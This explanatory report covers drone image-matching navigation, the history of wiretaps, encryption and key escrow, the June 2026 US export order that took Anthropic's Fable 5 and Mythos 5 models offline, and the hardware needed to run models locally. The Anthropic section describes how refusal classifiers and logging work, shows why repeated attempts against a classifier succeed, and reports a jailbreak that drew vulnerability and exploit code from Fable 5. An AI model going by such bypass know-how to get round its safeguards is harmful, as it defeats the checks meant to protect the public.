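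Their software picks out buildings in the drone's video and joins the centres of neighbouring buildings to form triangles. It then searches a public Microsoft database of building outlines for a matching pattern of triangles and building shapes. Light and seasons change how a roof looks, but not its outline or its distance from the house next door.

The software found the right place on all seven flights when it searched 254 km², and on five of the seven when it searched 452 km², an area with up to 277,000 buildings. Any answer within 100 metres counted as correct, and the final errors were between 4 and 41 metres. Two older methods failed on every flight in both search areas. Triangles alone, without the building shapes, worked on only three flights.

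The researchers tested the method on only seven flights around one American city, all near midday. On the one flight with snow on the ground, the software mistook some snowy patches for buildings and took longer to reach the right answer. Each calculation took about a second on a consumer graphics card, which has more computing power than many small drones carry. Missing or displaced buildings also make the method less reliable, which could be a serious weakness in a city under bombardment.

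### Image matching on Russian drones

In October 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia had put image matching on its Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones. The drones carry stored pictures of their route and compare them with the view from an onboard camera. He said that ordinary Google images were enough for basic orientation, and that Russia had already used similar technology on smaller drones (NV, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, 2026).

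Most of the reports trace back to Beskrestnov, but Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, had also described the system, called Susanin, on 5 October. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that HUR later found Susanin on board a Geran-5 that had landed almost intact in a field. Beskrestnov and HUR are both official Ukrainian sources in wartime. The recovered drone is good evidence that Russia has installed the system, but it doesn't show how accurate the system is or how often it fails.

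Russia still uses satellite navigation. The drone that HUR examined also had an inertial system and a 16-element antenna of a type designed to keep receiving satellite signals during jamming. Mignone had written that Russian and Chinese weapons mostly added a single sensor to inertial guidance. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 now combine satellite, inertial and image navigation, which is closer to the layered design she wants the United States to adopt.

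In December, Beskrestnov said that Russia had also begun to study navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026) notes that this would require a large magnetic survey. HUR found an American magnetometer in the new Geran-4, but it was there to reduce gyroscope drift, and nothing in the account suggests that the drone was matching its readings to a map. According to Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026), the module that contains the magnetometer began appearing in late summer.

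Beskrestnov expects cheap Russian cruise missiles to use image matching on a large scale in 2027, and says Russian drones photograph Ukrainian territory almost every day. This is one adviser's forecast, but the daily photography would be consistent with it, since commercial pictures go out of date.

### What defenders can still control

Drones that navigate by image matching have weakened jamming as a form of control, but it still has some value against them. At night, in cloud or over featureless ground, they may have to fall back on satellites, and if a jammer blocks the satellite signals, they have only inertial navigation left.

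Defenders can also make the ground harder to recognise. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night, Ukraine may have to dim its lights, starting with roads and highways. This would make driving harder and may not work for long. The Geran-5 that HUR examined had a dual-band camera, and if one of the bands is infrared, the camera could probably still make out many roads in the dark. Beskrestnov has also asked people not to publish videos of strikes, because the Russians can use them to check how well their image recognition works.

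Maps are another possible point of control. An expert quoted in УНН's *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (2026) thought that large-scale use depended on Russia building a database of terrain images. Ukraine can slow this work by shooting down reconnaissance drones, but it can't withdraw satellite pictures that are already public, such as Google's. Governments have more control over magnetic maps, since detailed ones are scarce. Mignone wants American and British agencies to produce a better one quickly. Anyone could navigate by a published map, so the agencies would have to decide who gets access before releasing it.

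Export controls have not kept foreign electronics out of the drones. HUR counted 93 foreign-made components in the Geran-5 it examined, and Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) reports that American companies made more than three-quarters of the electronic parts in that drone's computer. Small electronic parts pass through many distributors, so they are much harder to track than advanced AI chips, which a few companies produce. Export controls may still raise the price of the parts or delay deliveries.

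Physical defences work regardless of how a drone navigates. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against the Gerans, and in November it shot down a Geran with a laser weapon. In October, h.ua reported that Ukraine had brought down almost 60% of the jet-powered Gerans over the previous three months. Interceptors have to reach each drone, whereas one jammer can affect every receiver within range.

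## Telephone wiretaps and end-to-end encryption

Police could once wiretap any suspect with the help of one telephone company. With end-to-end encryption, messages are already scrambled when they reach the company, so it cannot give police their contents. Investigators often have to get into the suspect's phone instead.

### Why police went to the carrier

For most of the twentieth century, a pair of copper wires joined each home telephone to a local exchange. An investigator with a court order could attach a recorder to the suspect's wires and hear every call. Suspects couldn't avoid the phone company without giving up the telephone, and they couldn't tell whether anyone was listening.

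By the early 1990s wiretapping was getting harder. Optical fibres carried thousands of calls at once, call forwarding sent calls to other numbers, and mobile phones moved around. Carriers still handled every call, but many of their new switches had no function for copying one customer's calls. The FBI asked Congress to require one, and in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

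CALEA requires a carrier's equipment to be able to isolate and copy one customer's communications, supply the numbers of the customer's incoming and outgoing calls, and deliver all this to agents outside the carrier's premises. The customer must not notice, and agents must not receive anyone else's calls. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment. The law preserved the police's technical ability to carry out wiretaps but gave them no new right to listen, and they still needed a court order.

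Two exceptions became important. The official text on the US government's govinfo site (2018) excludes companies from the definition of a carrier insofar as they provide "information services", a category that later covered most messaging apps. A carrier also doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the Act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network, but apps that only carry messages between their own users stayed outside it.

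### How two phones agree on a secret key

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Mobile networks encrypt calls between the handset and the mast, but the carrier has the key, so it can unscramble and copy them. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at each end have the key.

The phones have to agree on a key even though everything they send passes through companies that might be listening. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 29 and 2. Alice secretly chooses 5 and Bob secretly chooses 8.

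1. Alice calculates 2⁵ = 32, divides by 29 and sends Bob the remainder, 3.
2. Bob calculates 2⁸ = 256, divides by 29 and sends Alice the remainder, 24.
3. Alice calculates 24⁵, divides by 29 and gets a remainder of 7.
4. Bob calculates 3⁸, divides by 29 and also gets 7.

They get the same answer because both have found the remainder of 2⁴⁰, where 40 is 5 × 8. That answer, 7, is the key, and neither of them has sent it.

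The carrier has seen 29, 2, 3 and 24. To find the key, it must work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29. With numbers this small, that would take five attempts. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related calculation on curves, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer reverse either calculation in a useful time.

An app does all this on the phone, without the carrier's help. Of the four uses of a chokepoint, the carrier has mostly lost one, monitoring. It can still see when the phone connects to the app's servers and how much data it sends.

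The app's provider is better placed than the carrier to read messages. Its servers pass Alice's number to Bob and Bob's to Alice, so it could replace both with numbers of its own, agree on a separate key with each of them and read everything they send each other. Many apps let users compare codes that would reveal the substitution, but few people do. The provider also writes the software, and governments that want to read messages therefore now make demands of companies like Apple and Meta.

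### The Clipper chip

The US government anticipated the problem before most people had used encryption. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for telephones. The chip would give callers strong encryption while still allowing police to decrypt their calls, an arrangement called key escrow.

Every chip had its own permanent key, which the government split between two agencies so that a corrupt agency could not listen to calls on its own. At the start of a call, the two phones set up a temporary key. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one and transmitted the result with its serial number. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key and use them to recover the temporary one.

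The receiving chip checked for this police data and would not work without it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the check was too weak because it relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false data until some passed, and would then have the NSA's encryption without the police access. The search took too long to be convenient for a live call, but the flaw undermined the chip's main selling point.

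Clipper was also a poor product. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so customers had to trust that it was strong. Foreign buyers had no reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government. And because the scheme was voluntary, criminals could buy a different product. When the government published the proposal for comment, nearly all of the more than 300 responses opposed it. AT&T sold only a few thousand of the phones, mostly to the government itself, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

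Officials then suggested that private companies could hold the keys. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, argued that any such system would create new places to steal keys from, and that nobody knew how to run one securely for millions of users. Congress never required key escrow.

### Limits on exported key lengths

The government also used export controls. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions, so the limit also weakened products sold in the United States.

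Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

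The US government's standard for unclassified data used a 56-bit key, and the machine found one in 56 hours. A French researcher had already broken a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in 1995, using idle time on about 120 workstations.

The U.S. export limits also did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Companies in other countries sold it, and American firms complained of losing business to them. Supporters of PGP, a free email encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

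In 1996 the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way to recover the keys. By January 2000 it had largely given up and let companies export most products with keys of any length after a single technical review. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it.

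### Encryption in the wiretap figures

For years after 2000, hardly anyone encrypted their messages, because it took effort. That changed when large services began encrypting messages for them. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users in April 2016, and Meta made it the default for Messenger in December 2023. About 97% of mobile messages now go through apps rather than as traditional texts, according to the European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025).

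American courts publish a count of wiretaps every year. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used the figures for 2015 to argue that officials were exaggerating the problem encryption posed. Police had encountered encryption in only 7 state wiretaps, down from 22 the year before, and in 6 federal ones, together 0.3% of the 4,148 wiretaps that year.

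The argument was fair at the time but is weaker now. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 wiretaps (229 state and 296 federal) in which police encountered encryption, or 30% of the 1,735 that judges authorised. Police could not read the messages in 486 of the 525. Prosecutors had not yet reported on 329 of the year's wiretaps, so the true share may be higher.

The total number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, and some of that fall must have causes other than encryption. The Drug Enforcement Administration alone went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, which it attributed to having cleared a backlog. But the figures leave out cases in which police didn't apply for a wiretap because they knew the suspect used WhatsApp or Signal, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

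### What investigators use instead

Police lost much of what they had learned from wiretaps and came to rely on other sources. The most direct is the phone itself, where messages have to be readable for the owner. Specialist companies sell tools that unlock phones and copy their contents, and by 2020 more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought them. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes how the argument over encryption, too, spread from live communications to stored data.

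Searching a phone is a different kind of intrusion from tapping a line. Police usually need to have the phone, so the suspect knows about the search. They also learn about the past instead of hearing a plan as it develops. A phone may hold years of messages and photographs, many from people who are not suspected of anything. Before approving a wiretap, an American judge must find that ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work. The order lasts at most 30 days unless renewed, and agents must try not to record irrelevant conversations. A phone search requires only an ordinary search warrant, and there is no national count of such searches.

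Metadata, meaning who contacted whom, when and from where, survives encryption to varying degrees and can be very useful to investigators. The European Commission cites a Spanish investigation, solved in 2019, in which stored location data led police to a missing woman and ruled out other suspects. In the United States, police can collect the numbers a phone contacts after certifying that the information is relevant to an investigation, a much lower bar than for a wiretap. Since 2018, however, they have generally needed a warrant for a week or more of past location records. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law requiring companies to store metadata, and the Commission has been considering a replacement.

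Police can also hack a whole service. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, and read millions of messages as criminals sent them. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure of nearly €900 million. It worked partly because so many of EncroChat's customers were criminals, which made reading everyone's messages easier to justify than it would be on WhatsApp, where the same operation would expose billions of people.

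### Pressure on suppliers in Britain and the EU

Police can sometimes get the same messages from a company's backups. Apple normally has the keys to most of what customers store in iCloud. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys on customers' devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a court order.

Britain responded with a technical capability notice, a secret order under its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to keep the ability to hand over data. Apple received one and withdrew the feature from British customers in February 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September.

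The government refused to confirm any of this until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on the point (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges confirmed Apple had received a notice but have not decided whether it was lawful. A hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. The government has arguably already got much of what it wanted, since British customers no longer have the feature. Apple's message encryption stayed on, but a standard iCloud backup can contain the key needed to read the messages.

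The EU has concentrated on detecting child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Because providers can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before encryption, which is known as client-side scanning. A temporary regulation lets companies scan voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted messages, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains.

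Talks on the permanent law are due to finish on 8 December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Irish presidency of the EU Council has proposed deleting the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the wider plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter opposing it.

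### The "going dark" dispute

The FBI has used the phrase "going dark" since about 2010 for its loss of access to communications. Critics reply that police have never had so much information, because people now store so much on phones and with online companies. The two claims are compatible. According to the European Commission, requests to service providers for data tripled between 2017 and 2022, while over the same period the content of most app messages became practically impossible to intercept.

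Police have sometimes weakened their case. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated the number of locked phones it could not open, claiming nearly 7,800 when the real figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The recent wiretap figures are much better evidence and show a real loss, but they don't measure how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

Officials say that encryption should be treated like a locked door. A British government spokesperson pointed out that a judge can authorise police to enter a home or open a parcel, and that Apple had been lawfully helping investigators for years. Opponents argue that a way into an encrypted service might expose all its users, whereas a way into one home does not open the others. EDRi's *Academics technologists and other experts call for a key role* (2025) cites a wide scientific consensus that police access to end-to-end encrypted messages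 would create weaknesses that criminals and repressive governments could exploit.

Past attacks on wiretapping systems support the experts. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone carriers and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. The US government's cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. These attacks are a reason to doubt promises that only the police will use a wiretapping system, though they don't prove that a secure one is impossible.

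It is also unclear how many criminals police would catch with a new form of access. Two technical officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about it. The evidence since then is mixed. Many criminal groups moved to ordinary encrypted apps after police broke up networks like EncroChat, but they had little choice because those networks had closed. A careful criminal could switch to Signal, whose source code is public, or to a modified copy run by someone beyond the reach of a court. With access to the most popular apps, police would probably still catch many people who never change their phone's default settings.

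## Withdrawing a hosted AI model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A company that hosts an AI model still has the kind of access that telephone carriers lost to encryption. It runs the model on servers it owns or rents, so it normally has to receive every request in readable form to answer it. It can also refuse requests or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government used this control to cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's two newest models in a single evening.

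### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

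Anthropic gave the model only to members of its Project Glasswing programme, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By June the programme had about 50 partners, which had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

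Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could grant or withdraw each user's access individually. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the US government approved a list of 111 additional organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China, and asked Anthropic to cut it off. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly did. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

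Only one customer lost access, which is about as precise as denial can be. But the growing list had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before the next models came out.

### What a provider can control

A provider has six main ways to control a hosted model, and each can fail for its own reason.

| Control | What the provider does | What it depends on |
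|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | Links each request to an account and checks who owns it | Asking for the right information, and customers not lying |
| Logging | Stores requests and answers for later review | Customers accepting storage, and someone reviewing the logs |
| Refusing requests | Blocks requests or answers that look dangerous | Telling an attacker from a defender |
| Updating safeguards | Changes the blocking software for everyone at once | Users having no copy of their own |
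| Limiting regions | Turns away users in certain countries | Knowing where users are, which they can hide behind a relay or a reseller |
| Withdrawing the model | Stops running it | Nobody else having the weights, and cloud partners cooperating |

Refusing requests is the hardest to do well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company first trains the model to decline dangerous requests, then uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers and block anything that looks like part of a cyberattack. Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, such as the flaws in a piece of code, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. These blocked requests form a "safety margin", and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, is more likely to unlock something in that margin than something dangerous.

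OpenAI uses similar layers. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can check the account's other conversations for signs of persistent misuse.

Refusal works much better with logging. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts at some trick, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

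1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A provider that keeps logs can notice the 99 failures and close the account. This helps explain why Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of customers' data with its next public model, which it admitted was bad for its relations with them. If the same classifier also wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, it would block 10,000 out of every million.

### From launch to shutdown

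On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, which went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited AI companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

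Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. At least five other companies contacted officials.

At 1 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about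 10 pm.

Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card doesn't show its owner's citizenship, and one company's account may serve employees from dozens of countries. Because Anthropic couldn't identify customers well enough, the only one of the six controls left to it was the bluntest, a worldwide shutdown of both models. Its older models, which the order did not cover, stayed available.

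### The terms for switching the models back on

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and after two weeks of talks Commerce began to ease the order. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

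Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

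Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked ordinary coding requests more often too. An older model, Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests. Because everyone used the model on Anthropic's or its partners' servers, the company could make the change for all users at once.

The government got similar results from OpenAI without a formal order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. After more testing by the Center for AI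 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." That was formally correct, since the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still offline, which gave it a strong reason to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

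### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never as broadly as in the June 2026 order.

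Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied partly on a rule about such agencies and partly on a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites an export control expert as saying that Commerce had never used that power before. Lutnick's reason fitted the order poorly, because Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries and in practice the order mostly extended the block to people in allied ones.

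It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But they never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them.
- **The answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop certain controlled products, and some answers might help a person build tools for a cyberattack. This could justify blocking those answers. It would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate them from the rest.
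- **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, noting that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code.

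According to the essay, the government will probably reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign AI companies, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay's answer is that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously recover the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without recovering its code. Still, the risk of large-scale copying hardly seems to justify barring a single foreign user who asks a few questions.

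Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that Congress had meant these powers to cover publicly available AI systems. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters did not need sign-off from other departments.

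Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than go to court, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had no order left to overturn. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but the announcement did not mention hosted models.

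### The dispute over evidence and proportion

The two sides disagreed about what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it refused. He said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Both accounts come from interested parties, several of them anonymous, and there is no public record of the calls.

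It is easier to judge what the jailbreak could do, because Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, saw Amazon's report through Anthropic and said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

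Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Kessler, however, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". The government's case would be much stronger if it had published that evaluation. On the public evidence, the specific jailbreak looks like a weak reason for withdrawing the model.

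Another argument for the order doesn't depend on the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government, so the government could be sure its own security systems were strong enough. If better attacks were coming, even a few weeks to prepare might have helped. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing partners, who were using it to find and fix flaws, so it slowed some of the work it was supposed to allow time for.

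Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, but it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It said that such a standard would stop nearly every new model. Critics replied that Anthropic had invited the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

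Others suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This doesn't prove a motive, but it made the order harder to present as a neutral safety measure, particularly as the government had reportedly planned no similar controls for comparable models.

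Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in AI models. Some such remedies were technically available in June. The government could have set a deadline for a new classifier, or limited the models to vetted organisations while Anthropic built one. It eventually did both, but only after a worldwide shutdown.

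The shutdown may have longer-lasting drawbacks. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the EU to have its own AI. Farrell and Newman's account of hubs predicts this reaction.

### Chinese talks about limiting foreign access

In July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including ones not yet released. The talks covered closed and open models, and officials considered treating leaks as national security offences, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies at the meetings.

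As of July, the Chinese government had not published a rule or made a decision. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told visitors from the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). This is consistent with the Reuters report, since officials can discuss a policy for months before asking anyone to follow it.

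China's government has promoted open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Semafor notes that restrictions on these models could undermine that pitch and raise costs for American businesses that use Chinese models.

### Models the order could not reach

China could stop its companies from publishing new weights, but neither China nor the United States could withdraw the ones people already have. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone with a copy of Kimi and suitable hardware could still use it to find those flaws, and a letter to its developer would not have stopped them.

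The order did limit access to abilities that only hosted models had. Mythos 5 could do much more than find the flaws in Amazon's report, and for two weeks nobody outside the US government's control could legally get those abilities from Anthropic. But Mythos 5's advantage over other hosted models was already shrinking. On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By 26 June OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared.

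OpenAI's model was also hosted, so the government could still ask the company to hold it back. The government will no longer have that option once some developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

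## Running AI models on one's own hardware

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without an account or the developer's permission. Their computer needs enough memory to hold the weights and must read them quickly enough to answer at a useful speed. A gaming PC now meets both conditions for small and medium-sized models, but the best open-weight models need many times more memory.

### Memory

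Each weight, or parameter, is a single number. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, to store each one, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. Users can shrink a model by quantisation, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the values in one group are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. The answers get slightly worse, but the model needs only a quarter of the memory:

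70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB

The computer also needs memory for the conversation. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the computer stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. It estimates that an RTX 5090 can hold a 4-bit model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can need 20,000 tokens per answer. That takes about 16 GB and lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

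The 70-billion-parameter model is therefore too big for one card even at 4 bits. It would fit on two cards, or on a high-end desktop or laptop whose graphics processor can use a large main memory.

### Speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight in an ordinary model. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the processor then has to read all the weights again. This sets a limit on speed:

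tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. At 400 GB a second, which a high-end laptop can reach, the 4-bit model produces at most 400 ÷ 35, or about 11 tokens a second. The 16-bit version produces at most about 3.

Eleven tokens per second is roughly eight English words per second, which is faster than most people read. But an AI agent may write a million tokens during a long task, which would take about a day at that speed.

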